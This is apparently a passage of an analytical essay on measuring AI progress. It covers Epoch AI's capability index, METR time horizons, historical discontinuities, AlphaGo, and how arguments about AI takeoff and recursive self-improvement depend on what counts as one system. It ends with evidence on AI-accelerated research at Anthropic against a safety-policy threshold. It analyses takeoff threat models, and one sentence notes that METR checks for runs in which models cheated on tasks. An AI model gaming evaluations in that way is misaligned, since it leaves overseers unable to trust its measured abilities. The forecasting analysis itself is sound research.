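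If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is about a 60% chance that Fable 5 is really better than GPT-5.5 Pro, and about a 94% chance that it is better than ordinary GPT-5.5. These figures are only a rough guide, because the errors are probably not independent. Both scores rely on the same estimates of how hard the benchmarks are.

Epoch AI's earlier scores support this. In a table from the summer of 2026, Fable 5 scored 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29, so Fable 5 did not set a record. Without the Pro modes, Fable 5 was 2.37 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and did set one. By September, it held the record with or without them.

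### GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and a changing scale

Scores can change in this way because Epoch AI estimates all of them together, so it is risky to subtract a score in one table from a score in another.

On September 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's trend, extended to Astra's release on September 3, was at 165.3, so Astra was about 18 days ahead. Epoch AI rounded the score to a whole number, so the lead could be anywhere from 5 to 31 days. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose from 161.06 in the September 1 table to 162, although the model had not changed, so part of Astra's lead may come from a shift in the whole scale. The safest reading is that Astra was roughly on trend.

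Astra's lead over the previous best model depends on whether Fable 5.1 counts as a new system. Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1. If a chart left out minor updates and compared Astra with the original Fable 5, using its score from September 1, the lead would be about 3.5 points. But the trend would have risen by 3.3 points in the 86 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Astra, so the larger lead would put Astra less than a week ahead of the trend.

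In November, Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model. Its *Our latest work* lists a November 4 report on the change, which Epoch AI says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets it compare models directly. Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index.

The best score was then 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page about a model from November 2025. The September trend line would have reached only about 168 by then. The scores of old models had also changed, so this gap doesn't by itself show that AI had jumped four months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 149.97 in the September table to 152, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at about 153. Opus 4.5 was the fourth-best model at its release by the September scores, but the second-best by the November scores.

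Some of the five points above the old trend may be real progress. To find out how much, a researcher would have to fit a new trend to the November scores of all the earlier record-holders.

### GPT-5 against three earlier models

The difference between a raw step and a jump is clearest for GPT-5, because people have compared it with very different predecessors. Its ECI was 2.49 points higher than that of o3-pro, released two months earlier, and 23.81 points higher than that of the first GPT-4. The second gap is almost ten times as large, but it covers 2.4 years.

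We need a past rate to turn these steps into jumps. From the first GPT-4 to o3-pro, the best ECI rose by an average of 9.5 points a year. The table also shows the result at 14 points a year, the rate for reasoning models.

| GPT-5 compared with | Days between releases | Raw step | Jump at 9.5 points a year | Jump at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 58 | 2.49 points | 38 days ahead | 7 days ahead |
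| o3 | 113 | 2.94 points | None | 36 days behind |
| First GPT-4 | 877 | 23.81 points | 38 days ahead | 256 days behind |

At 9.5 points a year, GPT-5 is 38 days ahead whether we start from o3-pro or from GPT-4. This has to be so, because we used those two models to calculate the rate. Let S be the new score at time t, S₀ the old record at time t₀, and r the yearly rate. The formula can then be written as

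jump = (S/r − t) − (S₀/r − t₀)

The second bracket has the same value for every old record on a straight line with slope r. Comparing a new system with the previous version therefore gives the same jump as comparing it with the previous generation, as long as both older models were on that line. The raw steps will still differ greatly, because more time for progress has passed since the previous generation.

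The last column shows where this method fails. Most of the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came before reasoning models, when the ECI was rising much more slowly than 14 points a year. If we apply the newer rate to the whole period, GPT-5 looks more than eight months late. A comparison over a shorter period avoids this problem but is more sensitive to error in the two scores. The comparison with o3 gives no jump at the lower rate, because o3 was about five weeks above the line.

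### Comparing whole generations

Epoch AI also compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Before GPT-5 came out, models already scored close to the maximum on most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score, so Epoch AI mostly used different tests for the two steps. The main exception was the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

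METR gives AI agents software tasks and records how long human experts need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

The time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second step also took less time, so the smaller multiple doesn't by itself show a slowdown. Epoch AI's copy of METR's data has the figures needed to adjust for the difference in time.

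| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Average doubling time since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.15 minutes | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.36 minutes | 6.5 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 6.2 months |

The horizon therefore doubled slightly faster in the second period. Compared with the growth rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4, GPT-5 arrived about a month and a half ahead of trend. The 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 67 to 271 minutes, or about one doubling in either direction, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI concluded that both steps were consistent with the longer trend.

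The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is almost the same size on the ECI as on METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon, so GPT-5's 23.81-point lead over GPT-4 would be 4.8 doublings. METR's data give 4.7.

#### Which GPT-4?

A comparison of generations still needs one version to represent each generation. OpenAI's November 2023 update of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.56 minutes. If we use that version, GPT-5's horizon is only 16 times as long, but the jump is larger after adjusting for time. At the same past rate, GPT-5 would be about five months ahead of trend, because the November update was well below the trend for its date. Adjusting for time doesn't help much when the baseline is an unusually weak or strong model.

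Epoch AI had the same difficulty with ordinary benchmarks, and couldn't find results for the original GPT-4 on three of them. It used the June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond and for MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. For OTIS Mock AIME, it used a version from April 2024. Epoch AI describes the resulting gains as a loose lower bound because it assumes the later versions were better.

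That assumption is doubtful for the June version. In the September 2026 table, the first GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.19 and the June version has 121.92. Measured from the June version, GPT-5's gain would be 28.1 points instead of 23.8. The intervals for the two versions overlap, so the June version may not have been worse, but using a later version as the baseline does not always give a conservative estimate of the gain.

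The choice of version also affects how long a model appears to have led. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year. The next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4 lost first place to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, by 0.32 points. If GPT-4 and its updates were counted as one model and given the best version's score, GPT-4 would have kept the lead until May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

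### One series or several

Researchers sometimes split a series by type of model. Epoch AI fits separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models in the ECI, and finds that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6.

The September table has 18 records from GPT-4 to Fable 5 if we treat all models as one series, and 23 if we treat reasoning and non-reasoning models as separate series. One of the five extra records is GPT-4.5, which had the best score of any non-reasoning model in February 2025, although o1 had already scored 5 points higher.

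It also hides the biggest jump in the data. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.64, which was 6.64 points above the previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best score had risen by 3 points a year over the 15 months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so o1-mini was a jump of two years by AI Impacts' formula. Three months later, o1 added another 6.03 points, the second-largest step in the table.

In a separate series for reasoning models, o1-mini is the first entry and o1 the second. AI Impacts requires two earlier points to calculate a jump, so neither model can be one. The first reasoning model with enough earlier points is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, which was only 1.96 points ahead of o1.

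The jump still appears as a gap between the two lines when the series is split into reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models, which equals almost nine months of progress at the rate for non-reasoning models. Anyone who splits a series should report the gap between the lines as well as their slopes.

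The boundary between the groups is also partly a matter of convenience. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including GPT-4.1, which does no extended reasoning. This does not affect the records, because GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 points less than GPT-4.5 and would not have set a record in either series.

#### How one merged entry shrank a jump

The size of o1-mini's jump also depends on how Epoch AI listed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A table from late 2025 has one entry for the model, with a score of 132.32 and a date in May 2024. The September 2026 table lists the May 2024 version at 127.17 and the September 2024 version at 132.69. The older table apparently combined the later version's ability with the earlier version's date.

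Counting Gemini 1.5 Pro as one entry instead of two put it ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cut o1-mini's lead from 6.64 points to 4.11. It also lengthened the time since the last record from 84 to 111 days. Using the same past rate of 8.3 points a year for both tables, o1-mini's jump is about seven months with two Gemini 1.5 Pro entries and about two months with one.

The past rate of improvement matters just as much. The 8.3 points a year come from a series that Epoch AI extended back to December 2021, when scores were rising quickly. Starting the series with GPT-4 instead gives 3 points a year and the two-year jump. Nobody disputes that o1-mini was a large advance, but its size in months depends on where the series starts and how many versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro it includes.

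#### Land speed records

AI Impacts found a similar effect in the history of the land speed record. When it treated all the records as one linear trend, no record was ten or more years ahead of that trend. When it divided them into several linear trends, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

The British cars Thrust2 and ThrustSSC show how this can happen. Thrust2 reached 633 miles per hour in 1983, and ThrustSSC reached 714 in September 1997. The first official record, in 1898, was 39 miles per hour, so by 1983 the record had risen by an average of 7 miles per hour a year. At that rate, ThrustSSC's gain of 81 miles per hour would have taken 11.5 years. It took 14, so ThrustSSC was behind the trend.

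But progress had almost stopped after a burst of records by jet-powered cars in the 1960s. The record rose by an average of only 1.8 miles per hour a year from November 1965, when it was 601, to 1983. At that rate, ThrustSSC was 30 years ahead, though starting the slow period at a different date would change that figure. Both calculations are correct, but the shorter trend is a better guide to what people in 1996 should have expected, because most of the rise since 1898 had come from changes in technology that were long over.

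A narrower series can still be useful when the full one is missing. AI Impacts had little data on the world's largest ships before the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, but it knew the sizes of Royal Navy ships, and a recent one had been the largest ship of any kind. The world record can never be below the naval record, and the two were equal at that point, so the world record could not have risen faster than the naval one up to then. The naval trend therefore gave a maximum for the past rate of growth, and the *Great Eastern* was a jump even if ships had been growing that fast.

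The same reasoning would apply to AI. If a publicly released model holds the record among all models, including private ones, the record for all models can't have risen faster than the record for released models.

### Models that nobody measured

All these calculations assume that the dataset includes the earlier record-holders. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It also tests some models for research or out of curiosity.

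METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. It chooses a scaffold and tries it on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Staff check for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of its token budget. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. A chart of time horizons therefore lacked GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 Pro, from the same family, had just set the ECI record.

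When a record-holder is missing from the dataset, the next model's jump includes the missing model's gain as well as its own. Suppose the true records are four hours in January, six in March and eight in May. With all three included, the May model raises the record by a third. If the March model is missing, the May model doubles it. Adjusting for time removes most of this effect, because the gap since the last record also grows from two months to four.

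Adjusting for time can't help when the test is too easy. METR says its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If one model's true horizon is 20 hours and the next one's is 60, METR can't reliably measure the size of the jump with those tasks.

The ECI has the same problem when its benchmarks become too easy. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index to estimate how precisely a single result determines a model's ECI. A score of 50% on the hardest level of FrontierMath would give an ECI of 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75 points. A score of 95% would give 176, with an uncertainty of 4 points. At 14 points a year, the uncertainty grows from less than three weeks of progress to about three and a half months, so a jump by the strongest model is the hardest to measure.

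Unreleased models can also change the estimated rate. In November 2026, METR estimated, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Globaia, METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A public dataset would not have included those models.

### Estimating acceleration from the best models

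To find out whether AI progress has sped up, researchers usually look only at frontier models, those with the best score at release. Otherwise, small models can dominate the average. On one day in September 2024, Alibaba released six sizes of its programming model Qwen2.5-Coder. The largest has an ECI of 119, while the average of the six is 107. A trend through all models would fall if developers published more small versions, even if their best models kept improving.

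The drawback of this approach is that the result depends on very few entries. Epoch AI's study of progress up to December 2025 used 149 models, but only 17 were frontier models. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines and tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put that point at April 8, 2024, with a rise of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

Epoch AI then repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The merged entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the 17 frontier models. Splitting it into two correctly dated entries would lower the frontier in mid-2024 and probably move the estimated date later, closer to the arrival of reasoning models that September.

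Ho and colleagues found a similar speed-up of 1.95 times, also from April 2024. To test how quickly their method would detect a future acceleration, they generated artificial models and benchmarks and made the models' progress speed up on a known date. They calculated capability scores from the simulated test results, then fitted two lines to the frontier models' scores. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

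With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

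The method also detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. If there were a 20% chance of a real acceleration in some period and the method never missed one, a detection would be right only about 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, together with other evidence.

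#### Four ways of choosing the entries

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests directly whether the choice of entries could explain the speed-up. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- **Records only:** each model that beat all earlier ones.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- **Daily maximum:** the best score available on each day, which stays level until the next record.
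- **Daily interpolation:** a straight line from each record to the next, with a value for every day.

Interpolation deals with the extra gain in scores that more frequent releases can cause. Suppose a company's technology improves steadily by 12 points a year. If it releases a model every six months, the best public score is on average three months, or 3 points, behind what the company could release. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap shrinks to half a month, or 0.5 points. The daily maximum gains an extra 2.5 points during the switch, even though the technology improves at the same rate.

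Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each version of the data and tested how well each curve predicted later scores. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working machine-learning code.

The main conclusions were the same for all four ways of choosing entries. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, usually fitted best, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up.

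This is good evidence that frequent releases and minor variants did not create the acceleration. Leaving out the Pro modes also makes little difference, lowering the recent ECI rate only from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year, still about twice the earlier rate. But the acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. The three measures that show it mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers.

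A trend fitted only to records also reacts slowly when progress stalls. Between Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026 and the end of August, no new model in Epoch AI's table beat it. By August 27, the extended trend line had reached 165.0, while the best score was still 162.5. The pause didn't lower the fitted trend, because a period without records adds no points to it. A series of daily maximums would have shown the pause as it happened.

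## What the choice of unit does to arguments about AI takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. People disagree about how sudden it would be, and one common argument for a gradual takeoff draws on the history of technology:

1. Large jumps are rare in past technologies.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
3. So a large jump in AI is unlikely.
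4. An abrupt takeoff would require a large jump.
5. So an abrupt takeoff is unlikely.

The fourth step is easy to leave unstated, but it depends more than the others on what counts as one system.

### How rare were large jumps?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from AI Impacts' search through 37 technological trends, summarised in Grace (2020). Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Five more were clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of their trends, but those trends were too irregular for this to be remarkable.

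AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) now covers 38 trends, which the researchers picked because they thought these might contain large jumps. Only 12 had a large, clear one. Because of how the trends were picked, AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar technologies, though it followed some trends for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

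The number of jumps depends partly on the unit. The ten events produced 14 large, clear jumps, because one event can be a jump in several trends. The Atlantic flight of 1919 counts twice, once for the speed of carrying passengers and once for the speed of carrying weapons.

AI Impacts also reports that on average 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, clear jumps. That rate depends on how many small improvements people recorded. Adding two near-copies after every data point would lower it to about 0.5%, even though the history would be the same. The share of a trend's total progress that came from large, clear jumps, which averaged 14%, is less sensitive to this. By any of these measures most progress was gradual, so the first premise holds up well.

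The second premise is harder to assess, because some of the jumps came from the rules for entering a series. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so none appeared in the series for crossing speed. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By 1919 aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the fastest liners, and all that progress entered the series at once. An AI test that gives no marks until a system can finish a whole task could produce a similar jump.

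The fourth step is the weakest. An abrupt takeoff could happen without any jump of ten years, AI Impacts' lower threshold. Suppose AI progress becomes four times as fast. A company that releases one model a year would then make four years of progress with each release, which is a jump of three years. For a company that releases a model every month, each release would be a jump of three months. Neither company's models would appear in AI Impacts' list, but after five years both companies would have made 20 years of progress.

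AI Impacts did find large changes of speed of this kind. The highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The airspeed record went from rising by 16 miles per hour a year to rising by 129. The history of technology is therefore good evidence against a single AI release a century ahead of its time, but much weaker evidence against years of very fast progress.

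### What Christiano, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Drexler count

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) makes the best-known case for a gradual takeoff. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone has extremely powerful AI, someone will have slightly less powerful AI that has already transformed the world.

Christiano measures takeoff by the growth of the world economy, so his test doesn't require counting AI systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double over a four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it ever doubles in a single year (100% growth).

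But Christiano's premise about slightly worse versions depends on the unit. If every checkpoint counts as a version, the premise is almost always true, because every model has a slightly weaker predecessor from a few hours earlier in its training. That predecessor can't have transformed the world in those few hours, though. His conclusion follows only if people have used the weaker systems widely for months or years, so his unit has to be a system in use.

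Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, replied to Christiano in a written exchange published in November 2021. He argued that people can't use a smooth curve for some measurable quantity, such as how well a model predicts text, to predict when a particular ability will appear. He thought people could usually find a smooth measure afterwards, but that this was little help in advance. He also doubted that weaker AI would show up much in economic output, because regulations and slow institutions could hold it back until far stronger AI arrived.

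Yudkowsky's unit is a single AI, or a single project, that crosses a critical threshold. In earlier essays he compared this to the first nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one further fission, and grows exponentially if each causes slightly more than one. A list of reactors ranked by that number would show only a tiny improvement at the point where the reaction starts to grow. Adding more versions to a chart does not answer this argument, because two versions can be very close together and still lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

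The economist Robin Hanson debated AI takeoff with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008 and has returned to the subject since. He asks how "lumpy" innovation is, or how much of it comes from a few big ideas instead of many small ones. He argues that small ideas matter more in most fields, and he sees little sign that AI is different. He therefore doubts that one small team could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

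Hanson's unit is an innovation, which doesn't correspond to a leaderboard entry. A release may combine 50 small ideas, or it may contain only part of a big idea that reaches the public over ten releases. So a large jump between two models is weak evidence against Hanson until someone finds out how many separate improvements went into the new one.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, predicted in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that there would be many AI services, each doing a limited task, instead of one general agent. Some services would help to develop others, so progress could still be very fast. If the unit is a service, there is no single date on which "AI" passes human level, and a jump in translation need not come with a jump in engineering. Since then, developers have mostly built and sold general models that can translate, program and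 do research. But routers and scaffolds still combine several models and tools under one product name, which is closer to what Drexler described.

| Writer | Main unit | What would count as abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Systems in wide use, measured by world output | Output doubles in one year without first doubling in four |
| Yudkowsky | One AI or project | It crosses a critical threshold and rapidly becomes far more capable |
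| Hanson | One innovation | A few ideas let one team outgrow the rest of the world |
| Drexler | One service | Many services improve very quickly, perhaps with no single leader |

So these writers can agree about the facts and still disagree about whether a takeoff was abrupt. If one company released a slightly better model every week and overtook the rest of the world in six months, no single release would look like a jump, but Christiano, Yudkowsky and Hanson would all call the takeoff fast.

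### AlphaGo as one system or four

AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, became a test case for these views. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built four main versions. The first beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The second beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. The third, called Master, won 60 online games against professionals around New Year 2017. DeepMind described the fourth, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. It had learned only from games against itself.

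DeepMind's 2016 and 2017 papers on AlphaGo rate all four versions on an Elo scale. In the 2016 paper, the best earlier program was Crazy Stone, at 1,929 points, and one amateur rank equals roughly 230 points. Go programs had been gaining one to two ranks a year. The jumps below are calculated using the slower rate, about 230 points a year, and assuming that Crazy Stone's rating was current in October 2015.

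| Version | Elo rating | Hardware used to play | Jump over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors | 5.3 years |
| Lee, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 of Google's AI chips | 2.2 years |
| Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 4.1 years |
| Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 0.6 years |

If AlphaGo's four versions count as separate systems, none reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. If AlphaGo counts as one system, with the rating and date of its last version, it is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone, a jump of about 12 years. Using the date of the first match instead would increase the jump to 14 years.

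The result depends just as much on the past rate of progress. If Go programs had been gaining two ranks a year, AlphaGo, counted as one system, would be a jump of about five years. Under AI Impacts' method, two surprising advances in a row would also establish a faster trend, which would shrink Master's jump. AlphaGo is therefore a ten-year jump only if someone counts all its versions as one system and assumes slow progress before it.

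Differences in hardware also affect the comparison. Crazy Stone's rating came from a machine with 32 ordinary processors. DeepMind also tested an early AlphaGo on a machine with 48 ordinary processors and a single graphics processor, where it rated 2,181, only 252 points above Crazy Stone, or about one year of progress. So most of the first version's lead came from using far more hardware. This comparison is a little unfair to AlphaGo, since its neural networks were designed for graphics processors, which Crazy Stone could not have used.

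For the later versions, holding hardware equal would have the opposite effect. Master was over 1,100 points stronger than the Lee version while using a twelfth as many chips, so software improvements must account for more than the whole gain.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero fitted his view better than Hanson's. One company had built a simple program that played Go better without the knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries. Hanson replied that people had long been building simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, and that one more such tool was little evidence about AI that could do almost everything. Hanson seems right about what a single game can show, but he didn't dispute how fast the progress was within Go.

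Counting every checkpoint as an entry removes the jumps. AlphaGo Zero improved fairly smoothly during training, with each checkpoint only a little stronger than earlier ones. But within 36 hours it went from random play to surpassing the version that beat Lee Sedol. Someone could accurately describe that training run as either gradual or sudden. People worried about takeoff mostly want to know how much time they would have to respond.

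### What "self" means in recursive self-improvement

Many arguments for an abrupt takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI then does this faster. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version in 1965, arguing that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

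Good described a succession of machines, whereas the later term "recursive self-improvement" suggests a single system that rewrites itself. Whether that happens depends on what we count as one system. If a system is one set of weights, it cannot improve itself, because any change to the weights makes a new system. If a system is a product, Claude improves itself whenever one Claude model helps Anthropic train the next.

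AlphaGo Zero was a succession of checkpoints, though people naturally say that it taught itself. The best checkpoint so far played games against itself, and DeepMind's program trained new checkpoints on those games. A new checkpoint replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. The process was not recursive in Good's sense, because a stronger Go player was no better at designing training methods.

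Recent work on AI research mostly describes a succession too. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects a model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably first with models less advanced than the leading ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models how AI may speed up AI research and development, as two of its co-authors explain in a note for METR (2026).

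A simple calculation shows why the feedback argument doesn't require a single system. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to produce a successor to its current model, and each successor is better by the same amount. If each new model cuts the time needed for the next one by 20%, the steps take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. The total for any number of steps never exceeds

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

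In practice some physical limit would stop the process, but progress would become extremely fast before then. If ideas become harder to find so quickly that each step takes 10% longer than the last, progress slows down instead. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on how long each step takes, not on whether the models share weights, a name or a developer.

Some other arguments do depend on one system that changes itself, or something close to it. An AI that could improve its own program while running might become much stronger within hours. Progress is much slower if each new model needs its own pretraining run, because every run takes weeks or months. If each run took two months and the developer did them one after another, there could be at most six a year. This limit applies only to progress that needs new base models, because developers can also improve the scaffold or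 train an existing model further.

Arguments that an early leader would keep the same goals as it became more powerful also require more than a succession of models, because a model that builds its successor might fail to give it the same goals, just as human developers might. The argument that one company could overtake all the others requires its improvements to stay inside the company, but they could pass from one model to the next.

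The distinction also matters for law. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement when regulating laboratories. A rule that covered only systems that edit their own weights would miss a company where each model does most of the work of building the next.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the first signs should appear in developers' own data. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Some of the developers' data became public in late 2026, and the results depend heavily on which models count.

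In its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fitted one line to the models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the speed-up depended greatly on which model was chosen as the breakpoint.

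| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Moving the break from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 more than doubles the later slope but hardly changes the earlier one. The later line is fitted to so few models that it depends mostly on Mythos Preview, whose score was very uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. A roughly twofold speed-up is therefore much more believable than a fourfold one. Anthropic attributed the speed-up to advances by human researchers.

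METR looked at the question again between August and October 2026, with far more access, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers unreleased models as well as released ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the scores but not most of the reasons behind that guess.

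#### Released models, internal models and snapshots

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, with no change in the speed of progress before or after it. It argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several different sets of models and reached a more cautious conclusion. The data fit a step at Mythos followed by a rise 1.63 times as fast as before. Because Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, part of METR's 1.9 may come from drawing one line through both classes. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large.

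Some of the internal entries may not be separate systems in any strong sense. dprkay noticed that two of them, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, had the same dates as released models and scored within 1.7 points of them, and guessed that each pair shared a pretraining run. Two days later, METR (2026) revealed that Model 3 Early was a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had not released until that day. So a shared date is poor evidence that two models are related.

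Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. A dataset could therefore have three entries (Model 3 Early, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2) for what may be a single pretraining run. Three nearly equal scores at about the same date would give that run extra weight in a fitted line, though they would not create a trend by themselves.

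#### One company or the whole industry

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same training method that sped up OpenAI a year earlier. In the public ECI, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The best score across the industry did not speed up twice, because OpenAI set most of the records after the first change and Anthropic took over the lead after the second. nostalgebraist's explanation is a serious alternative to METR's, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to decide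 between them.

Conversely, a total can accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd describes this for revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth among the leading companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, and to an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. A chart of the industry's revenue would show a sharp acceleration even if each company kept growing at its usual rate.

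#### A safety threshold of two

These choices matter in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double in a public report in August 2026. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Reasonable choices of models and methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. A policy with such a threshold should specify in advance which models count.

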